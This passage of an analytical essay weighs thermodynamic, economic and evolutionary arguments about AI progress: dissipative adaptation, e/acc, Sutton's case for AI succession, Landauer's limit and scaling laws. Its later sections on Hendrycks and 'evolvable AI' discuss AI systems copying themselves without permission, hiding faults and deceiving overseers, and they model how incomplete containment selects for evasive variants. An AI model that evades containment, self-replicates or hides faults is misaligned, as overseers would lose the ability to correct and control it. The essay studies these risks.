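The other terms are hard to hold equal. By Crooks's relation, a process that releases more heat is harder to reverse, so a high Ψ tends to come with a low R. Suppose A and B are equally likely, match in Ω and Φ, and differ only in that A releases 10 kT more heat. Then A must also be 22,000 times less likely to run backwards, so the two terms cancel, and the extra heat makes A harder to reverse but no more likely to happen. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises the same objection: a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point.

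England has been fairly open about the exceptions. In the 2014 paper, he and his co-authors reject the idea that the most likely path is simply the one that releases the most heat. A driven system can produce a lot of heat by cycling through the same states, but this doesn't make any outcome more likely, because Φ rises along with Ψ.

He has also pointed out that a structure that has absorbed energy in the past may stop absorbing it. For example, a loud note at the right pitch can make a goblet vibrate until it shatters, and the shards no longer resonate with the note. He therefore does not assume that dissipation must rise over time. Near equilibrium, his theory even reduces to an older result of Ilya Prigogine's, in which a system settles into the state where it produces entropy most slowly.

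More recent work makes a general law of rising dissipation look even less likely. Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, found a direct link between absorbed work and the chance that a quantum particle tunnels from one well to another, which supports England's idea in a very small system. But they describe adapted structures as good at either absorbing work or avoiding it. Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, note that physicists can use energy to predict which states a system in equilibrium will favor, but that driven systems in general have no equivalent quantity. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) describes cases where the heat released along the paths between two states does not determine which one the system will occupy more. That depends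 on the detailed transition rates, which a designer can choose to favor either state.

More dissipation also does not reliably make living things work better. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modeled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo through cells using the fuel molecule ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but kinesin's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Their model of a biological clock ticked most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

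Moroz and Chong rely on the principle that systems dissipate as fast as they can, which is stronger than England's. Physicists still dispute principles of this kind. According to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), critics have published counterexamples to the closely related principle of maximum entropy production, and its defenders reply that these fall outside its scope. The defenders may be right, but anyone applying the principle to economies would then need to show that economies fall within its scope.

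### From molecules to markets

England's equation applies to a system with surroundings at a constant temperature and an external source of energy. The universe as a whole has neither, as far as anyone knows, so his result can't show what the universe favors. Entropy production would also be a poor reason to think the universe favors AI. If the Sun became a black hole, its entropy would rise by a factor of about ten billion billion, a far larger increase than any civilization could produce by running data centers.

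The Earth roughly meets the conditions, but life makes little difference to how much entropy the planet produces. The lifeless Moon is darker than the Earth, so each square meter of it absorbs about a quarter more sunlight on average and produces roughly as much entropy. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If the Earth reflected 29.99% of the sunlight that reaches it instead of 30%, it would absorb about 17 terawatts more, so this slight darkening would increase the energy it dissipates by nearly as much as industrial civilization does.

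The progression from molecules to technology is a trend in Popper's sense. Moroz and Chong themselves say that only some single-celled species gave rise to multicellular life, and that only one social species developed technology that helps to build more of itself. The other species did not take these steps, and bacteria have thrived as single cells for more than three billion years. Moroz and Chong cite exponential growth in economic statistics as support. The statistics show that energy use rose, but they would look the same if people had burned coal simply because it was useful.

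England's earlier work on self-replication also sets a limit on growth rate. As *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) summarizes it, the more heat a self-copying system releases, the higher its maximum growth rate, and the more durable and organized it is, the lower that maximum. A maximum doesn't imply that systems are likelier to follow paths with higher dissipation, which the paper goes on to infer. Burning a kilogram of sugar releases all its energy as heat within minutes. Bacteria growing on the same sugar dissipate less because they keep much of the energy in new cells, and they leave more descendants.

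Markets fit the principle even less well, because they reward profit, and energy is a cost. An LED bulb uses about 9 watts to give as much light as an old 60-watt bulb, and people buy it partly for that reason. Britain used about a quarter less energy in 2023 than in 2000 while its economy grew by more than a third, though some of the saving came from moving factories abroad. An accelerationist can fairly reply that efficiency makes energy services cheaper, so total use may rise in the end, as it often has. But that is a claim about demand, which economists test with data on prices and consumption. Verdon's own company is designing chips meant to run AI on far less electricity, which makes business sense but would be a strange choice if the goal were dissipation.

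The notes also apply Fisher's theorem to markets. Under this theorem, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, which is the basis for their claim that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety. The theorem holds under Fisher's conditions. In the earlier example of 100 AI agents, half with fitness 1.2 and half with 0.8, the variance is 0.04, and selection alone raises average fitness from 1 to 1.04 in a generation. But fitness in a market means attracting money and customers. A profitable scam therefore has high fitness, and most people would welcome a ban on it even though the ban reduces variance.

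### Intelligence and human survival

None of the four terms in England's equation measures intelligence. A hurricane dissipates enormous amounts of energy without any intelligence, and a 1,000-watt heater releases as much heat as a 1,000-watt AI chip. Intelligence can help an organism find energy, which is the third step of the e/acc argument, but whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on the organism's circumstances. Sea squirts, for example, have a simple brain as larvae and lose most of it after they attach themselves to a rock.

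The equation also contains nothing about people. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* accepts this, saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. It argues that nobody need worry about a future of intelligent "zombies" with no inner experience, because conscious systems would outcompete them, but it offers no calculation or experiment to support this. The claim matters a good deal to the paper's case, since a universe full of busy machines that experience nothing would satisfy the thermodynamics just as well.

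The last step, from what the universe favors to what people should do, is open to Moore's and Huxley's objections, and claims of inevitability raise another. A manifesto quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* declares that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped." If so, it hardly needs a movement to defend it from regulators. If regulators can slow it, the outcome depends partly on what people choose, and they need some reason besides inevitability to choose acceleration. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also starts from thermodynamics, but it describes civilization as "actively fighting back the default settings of the cosmos." Both views are consistent with the second law, so the law can't be used to choose between them.

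### AI as humanity's successor

Samuel Butler had earlier made a similar forecast based on evolution. Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were "creating our own successors." He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that machines would look after people well because they would need them for maintenance and reproduction.

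Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he answered the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help. He pointed out that red clover can't reproduce without bees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the machines would end up in charge, since clover doesn't control the bees that pollinate it.

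Butler was at least half joking, but he didn't welcome the future he described. He called for "war to the death" against the machines and wanted them all destroyed. The people of Erewhon do roughly that, getting rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years.

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for succession to AI and not resist it. He made the case more carefully in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view that could control what happens, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession,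 either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable.

This is a better forecast than the thermodynamic one, because each premise is about AI or the people who build it. The second and third premises look much more plausible than they did a few years ago. The first is true but may not support as strong a conclusion as Sutton needs. Countries without a common government agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so. Cheap substitutes made that much easier than giving up advanced AI would be, so the example shows only that some coordination is possible without a common government.

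The last premise is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans mostly work for other people. Which comparison fits AI better depends on how large the gap in ability between AI and humans becomes and on who controls the copying of AI systems. Neither follows from evolutionary theory.

Sutton separates his endorsement from his forecast. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified. He prefers pride, and regards the change from beings that replicate to beings that others design as a great transition in the history of the universe. Someone who accepts his whole forecast can still side with Butler. Emmett Shear, once interim chief executive of OpenAI, applied a similar distinction to e/acc and effective altruism, a movement many of whose members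 worry about extinction from AI. In a remark quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023), he said they were mostly the same people, divided only by whether they thought the extinction of humanity was a problem. He is unfair to the many accelerationists who expect people to flourish, but he identifies a disagreement that no forecast can settle.

The best argument for taking pride in AI successors is that they learn from human writing, and so inherit something of human culture. Parents usually accept that their children will replace them, but they care what their children are like, and nobody would be consoled that the stranger killing them was more intelligent than they were. How much AI systems inherit depends on their training, which corresponds to transmission in the Price equation. Sutton's forecast would hold even if they inherited nothing worth having.

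Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks" from itself. This is true, but it is a judgment made by the species that benefited. Neanderthals, who died out while their close relatives spread across Eurasia, would have had good reason to object.

### Replies that need no physics

Accelerationists have better arguments than the thermodynamic one. The most serious is that a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that pauses may fall behind a military rival. "Accelerate or Die" exaggerates this problem, but the problem is real. Even modest differences in growth compound, so an economy that grows at 3% a year for 50 years ends up about 63% larger than one that started at the same size and grew at 2%.

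But people can choose to accept a competitive disadvantage. The argument is strongest when the danger from AI falls mainly on whoever comes second. If the danger is that everyone loses control of the technology, getting there first doesn't help much, and each competitor would do better if all of them slowed down together. They may still fail to agree, but the disagreement is then about how well they could check one another's compliance, and dissipative adaptation has no bearing on that.

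Another reply is that growth has been very good for people. In 1800 about four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in 25 do. Delay also harms people, including those who will die of diseases that faster research would have cured. This is probably the best reason to want rapid progress in AI, and anyone who favors a slowdown should count those deaths. But the evidence only shows a trend from a period when growth depended on human workers, who could bargain for a share of it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for succession, because a future without children would not include the benefit it cites.

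The notes also argue that central planners lack the information to steer a complicated society, and that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the point about information in 1945 without appealing to thermodynamics, and the history of planned economies supports it. It is a strong argument against a government choosing which AI products people should have, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test for a specific danger before release, as aircraft makers must show that a new wing won't break. Verdon also worries that restrictions on AI would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which is reasonable, though whether that happens depends on how lawmakers write the restrictions.

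Critics have tended to address these economic claims more than the physics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists e/acc's belief that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without limit, but objects most strongly to the movement's "blind faith in markets to guide technological development." Accelerationists could answer that objection with evidence about how markets have handled earlier technologies, without appealing to thermodynamics.

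## Physical limits and trends called laws

Some people argue from physics that AI will hit a ceiling, either because computation requires a minimum amount of energy or because an economy that keeps using more energy will eventually overheat the planet, whatever it uses the energy for. Both arguments rest on sound physics and calculable quantities. But a forecaster also needs to know how far away the ceilings are, and these ceilings are high.

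### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Before erasure the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The number of possible states has halved, so the entropy of the memory has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means they take in heat of at least

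E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, E is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists came close to this minimum in an experiment that used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two positions.

A data center that draws one gigawatt uses 10⁹ joules a second, enough in principle to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits. Today's AI chips use roughly half a picojoule (5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for a 16-bit arithmetic operation, so a gigawatt can power about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. Each operation uses about 170 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, but an ordinary circuit erases many bits per operation. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum for erasing that many bits.

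Ordinary chips will probably never reach Landauer's minimum. Heat makes a bit flip at random with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that each switch a billion times a second has about 10²⁵ chances a day to make an error. Keeping errors to about one a day requires an E of 58 kT, some 80 times Landauer's minimum. Chips could still become about 2,000 times more efficient before reaching that level. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which is close to its pace since 2000, they would reach it in under 30 years. So those who expect conventional chips to reach a physical limit this century may well be right.

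Computers may be able to avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Nobody has yet built a competitive machine of this kind. Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth, because the extra energy needed to pump their heat into warmer surroundings cancels the saving.

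The larger problem is that the argument limits how many bits a machine can erase, while forecasters want to know what the machine can do. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power, and a gigawatt is enough for 50 million brains. Better methods also get more out of each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the published designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that by 2025, better data had helped as much as 12 times the computing power would have, and better model design as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they matched about 44 times the computing power, without changing the energy used per operation. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Even so, nobody can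 derive a limit on intelligence from Landauer's limit without knowing the fewest operations that a given ability requires, and nobody knows that number.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The physicist Tom Murphy popularized a calculation of what this means for growth. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises about tenfold in a century, since 1.023¹⁰⁰ is 9.7. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,100 times as much. At that growth rate, human energy use would match the absorbed sunlight in a little under four centuries.

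A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate twice as much, the Earth would have to become 2^¼ times as hot, a 19% rise that would take its average surface temperature from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from the heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.016% | 0.01 °C |
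| 100 | 200 | 0.16% | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 1 °C |
| 300 | 20,000 | 16% | 11 °C |
| 380 | 122,000 | 100% | 55 °C |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and climate feedback. They apply to fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight.

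The calculation is a good argument against expecting energy use on Earth to keep growing at this rate for another four centuries. It has a firmer basis than Georgescu-Roegen's proposed law about matter. But it depends on the growth rate, which changes. World energy use has grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1980, and at that rate the crossing point is nearly six centuries away.

Waste heat matters even less to forecasts of AI over the next few decades. A one-gigawatt data center adds one part in 20,000 to humanity's energy use. If AI came to use as much energy as humanity uses today, the extra heat would warm the planet by about 0.01 °C. The power stations might be expensive or dirty, but those objections are separate from the one about waste heat.

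Waste heat limits how much energy people can use on Earth, but not how much computing they can do with each joule. If chips became a thousand times more efficient, people could do a thousand times as much computing without producing any more heat. Growth in conventional computing on Earth would still eventually have to end, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy and the planet can shed only so much heat. At that minimum, though, 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would power about 4 × 10³⁵ erasures a second, a million times the theoretical maximum for the gigawatt data center.

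### Entropy and the decay of alignment

Another argument applies the second law to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A system can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. Changes will therefore tend to make it worse, the argument goes, and alignment must decay as entropy rises.

Part of this is true. Developers change their systems constantly, and training for one trait can alter another that happens to be linked to it. But it isn't clear what quantity is supposed to be rising. The obvious candidate is the entropy that Claude Shannon defined for information:

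S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ would be the probability that the system pursues goal i. This entropy measures how unpredictable a system's goals are. A system equally likely to pursue a good goal and a bad one has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a system certain to pursue one goal has an entropy of zero, even if that goal is bad. The second law also doesn't require this entropy to rise, and training often lowers it by making a model more consistent.

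Even without the word "entropy", the argument that bad arrangements outnumber good ones settles the outcome only if changes are random. Training instead keeps changes that improve a measured result. For example, neural networks learn arithmetic even though nearly all possible settings of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) give wrong answers.

Even if alignment decays without upkeep, it need not get worse overall, just as a freezer need not thaw while it has power. If 2% of a system's sound behaviors go bad each month and developers repair half of the bad ones in that time, the bad share, m, settles where the two flows are equal. At that point 0.02(1 − m) = 0.5m, so m is about 3.8%. It can stay there as long as the developers keep up the repairs.

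AI systems won't run short of energy to repair their weights. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, the theoretical minimum energy for overwriting every bit, known as Landauer's limit, is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, less than the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. Weights that nobody changes don't drift, because computers store and copy files with error correction.

Developers may not know what to repair. If they miss most faults and fix only 5% each month, the bad share in the example settles at 29%. If a system hides its faults well enough, they may fix none. This is a good reason to worry about alignment, but it is a problem of detection rather than a law of physics, so better tests would help.

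### Moore's law and accelerating returns

People who forecast rapid progress also appeal to laws, though most of these are trends in Popper's sense. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers kept close to that pace for decades, partly because they planned around it. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling required over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

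A companion trend has already ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, which let designers make chips faster without making them hotter. Around 2005, leaking current stopped designers from lowering the voltage much further. Clock speeds had risen about a thousandfold from the early 1970s to that point, but have less than doubled since. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to build parallel processors instead, which turned out to suit neural networks well.

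In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over. He traced computing power per dollar back from microchips through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to the mechanical calculators of 1900. He forecast that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

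Unlike Henry Adams, Kurzweil plotted a measurable quantity, computing power per dollar, and it did keep rising, though more slowly than he expected. He thought $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023, but graphics cards that year offered less than a tenth of that. But his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which many researchers once dismissed, now looks reasonable.

Kurzweil's explanation of why progress accelerates is weaker. Better tools do help people build better tools, but this feedback doesn't guarantee exponential growth. If tools that are 1% better make improvement 1% faster, growth is exponential. If they make it less than 1% faster, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and if they make it more than 1% faster, the rate rises. Someone has to measure which is happening. Kurzweil also had no unit for progress in general. One of his charts plotted the time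 between milestones such as the origin of life, writing and the computer. People know recent history in more detail, so almost any such list will show the gaps getting shorter.

### Neural scaling laws

The laws most often cited in forecasts of AI today are neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as developers train it with more computing power. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. The loss for a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these numbers.

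In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan found that a language model's loss fell as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 3.00, three such increases give 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12, which are drops of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. If developers increase computing by the same factor every year, the formula implies that loss will fall by slightly less each year. Later versions of the formula add a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the floor makes the slowdown sharper.

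Scaling laws come closer to Popper's idea of a law than Moore's law does, because they are conditional. They predict the approximate loss if developers train a given kind of model on a given kind of data. But the exponent is a measurement, like the 2.7 for Lewontin's primroses, and the formula doesn't cover the effect of better training methods.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By a theorem of Shannon's, prediction is equivalent to compression, so the model is in effect learning to compress its data. Pachocki argued that other AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this stage. Whether better compression brings more intelligence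 is an empirical question, though so far it mostly has.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

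The size of the change is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the analysts fit the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the code sample is small, and that a change in how the models split text into pieces may have distorted the earlier figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The post is skeptical of this, and such an artifact would not easily explain a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

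In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its backlog of ideas and its unused computing power in quick succession. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of a little under 0.05 a year over the whole period. The recent rate may therefore be more a result of the delay than a guide to future progress.

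This explanation seems at least partly right. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, in part because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should level off once the backlog runs out, but if AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the loss should keep falling steeply. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with contributions from AI, could come as early as 2027.

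Other measures of AI progress changed speed at other times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many tests began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing. The index shows no break in 2026 like the one in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

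Much of the mismatch probably comes from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and doesn't affect its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. A law of AI progress based on loss would have left out most of the progress between 2023 and 2025.

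Test scores can mislead in the other direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, real work would lag the tests by only about 20 months. However, Naam finds that the gap has been widening, and if that continued, the lag would grow too.

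Physical limits on energy don't seem to explain any of these changes of pace. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations. At half a picojoule each, the operations would use as much energy as a gigawatt data center draws in 14 hours. If each operation erases a thousand bits, Landauer's minimum for the same training is about 80 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of an electric car's battery.

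The pace of AI progress depends partly on which training methods researchers find next, and Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict discoveries of that kind. Researchers could also run short of training data. Patel and Han note that if pretraining has improved mainly through better data, progress could stall unless AI-written text can substitute for more internet text.

The pace also depends on what companies decide to do. Pachocki proposed that they agree on limits to loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. As Lorica explains, a company held to such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about what to measure, but both assume that developers can choose to slow the trend.

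## The view that natural selection will make AIs selfish

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that developers will gradually lose control of AI's development because of competition. He expects the AI systems that are best at getting copied to spread, and to be selfish even if most developers would prefer otherwise. In "Evolvable AI", Müller and colleagues argue similarly but rely more on biology and on experiments with programs that copy themselves.

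### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions because armies, companies and individual users want different systems, developers reuse old weights, designs and training data in new ones, and people adopt some systems much more widely than others. He adds that the speed of selection depends on the number of generations, so a population of AIs that revise themselves many times an hour could change very fast.

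His next premise is that competition among companies and militaries drives the selection. AI is cheaper and faster than human labor, so they hand it more and more decisions. They check its work at first, but after months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous rivals tell theirs not to get caught. The rivals' agents have all the law-abiding agents' options plus some profitable illegal ones, so they tend to do better. Once AIs design their own successors, people have even less influence over what those successors are like.

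The last premise is that selection among competing agents tends to favor selfish traits. Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, for a trait that increases its bearer's copying at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer has a motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no idea what it is doing when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. Similarly, if a company has built one AI system deeply into its daily operations and can easily switch off another, the first is more likely to survive, whatever its goals. An assistant that only seems useful may also sell as well as one that is useful.

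Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, but suggests that better training objectives or agreements to limit competition could prevent this.

As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he contrasts Deep Blue, the 1990s chess program whose rules its engineers could inspect, with neural networks that nobody fully understands. Competition did help to drive this change, but customers were choosing better performance, and opacity was a correlated trait. Some other safety properties improved. For example, a modern assistant will usually obey a request in plain English to stop what it is doing, which Deep Blue could not have read.

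The example of the lawbreaking agents also depends on enforcement. Being willing to break the law helps an agent only if the profits exceed the cost of fines and lost customers, as Hendrycks recognizes. Where regulators catch most offenders, selection could favor the law-abiding agents instead.

### Kin selection and reciprocity

Animals often help one another, but Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms behind this mostly wouldn't protect people from AI, and that some would make things worse.

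One mechanism is kin selection. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favors helping a relative when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes as the helper. For full siblings r is ½, so selection favors helping when the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI system and a human r is zero, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favor helping. Between two copies of the same model competing against other models, r is close to 1. Kin selection would therefore lead AIs to favor one another over people. Hendrycks says that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

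Another mechanism is reciprocity. If two individuals will meet again with probability w, and the favor returned is worth b, helping is worthwhile when the expected return, wb, exceeds what the helper gives up. Suppose the helper gives up 1 and the favor in return is worth 3. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is more than one in three. But if AIs become so capable that a human favor is worth only 0.5 to them, helping people is never worthwhile, even if another meeting is certain. Hendrycks compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. A good reputation among people would lose its value to AIs for the same reason.

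He makes a similar argument about group selection. Teams of people and AIs would have to outcompete teams made up only of AIs, and they would do so only while the people contributed something.

This seems right about altruism that evolves unaided, but what people can offer doesn't depend only on their intelligence. People own the power stations and chip factories, and an AI system benefits a lot from their goodwill as long as they can cut off its electricity. Hendrycks could reply that competition will push people to hand over the power stations too. But selective breeding explains why sheepdogs help shepherds better than kinship or reciprocity does. Shepherds bred from the dogs that helped, and developers can similarly choose which AI systems to copy as long as they control the copying.

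### How AI could become evolvable

Müller and colleagues call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Parts of this already exist, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of their examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use repeated variation and selection to improve the written instructions that people give a language model. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning.

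In these cases people choose the goal and decide what to copy. Müller and colleagues worry about agents that can also obtain computing power and launch modified versions of themselves, and they cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. Such evolution could be much faster than in biology, because an AI system can write what it has learned into its successor's weights, while an animal's genes don't carry what it learned during its life. An AI system can also borrow useful code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from one another.

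Proponents of this view argue that selfish AI systems could become dangerous well before they matched human intelligence. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, yet it changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. People have weaknesses that a simple system could exploit, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for affection. The example shows that a manipulator needn't be smarter than its victim. But rabies has been around for thousands of years without coming close to threatening humanity, partly because people can work out how it spreads and vaccinate against it. To threaten humanity, an AI system would need to adapt faster than people could respond.

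A further argument is that imperfect containment selects for evasion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and that this selection is strongest when containment is strict but incomplete. Suppose a safety system deletes 99% of an agent's unauthorized copies in each generation, but only 50% of the copies of a rare variant that hides better. Each copy of the variant is then 50 times as likely to survive. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it becomes the majority in four generations. If the system instead deleted 10% of ordinary copies and 5% of the variant's, the variant's copies would be less than 6% more likely to survive, and it would need about 256 generations to become the majority.

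*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the conclusion that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete." The calculation doesn't require quite that much control. If each copy of the evasive variant makes fewer than two new copies per generation, deleting half of the new copies is enough to make the variant die out. Vaccinators never reached everyone at risk of smallpox, but they kept each case from causing more than one other on average, and the virus disappeared before it evolved a way around the vaccine. But software can copy itself far more than twice in a generation, so containment would have to be very good and start while there were still few copies.

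The same article describes a problem that arises even when people control all the copying. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but selecting AI systems for cognitive ability could also make them better at deceiving people. The ability to escape control would then be a correlated trait that develops without anyone selecting for it. This is probably the most worrying part of the case, because it doesn't require any AI to have already escaped human control.

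### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the best-known experiment behind these arguments, which ran on Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself into it, one instruction at a time. Each program got a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mainly older ones and those that made many errors.

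Ray made the copying slightly unreliable, with about one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. He gave the programs no task or score because he thought selection by a designer's criteria could never be as creative as natural selection.

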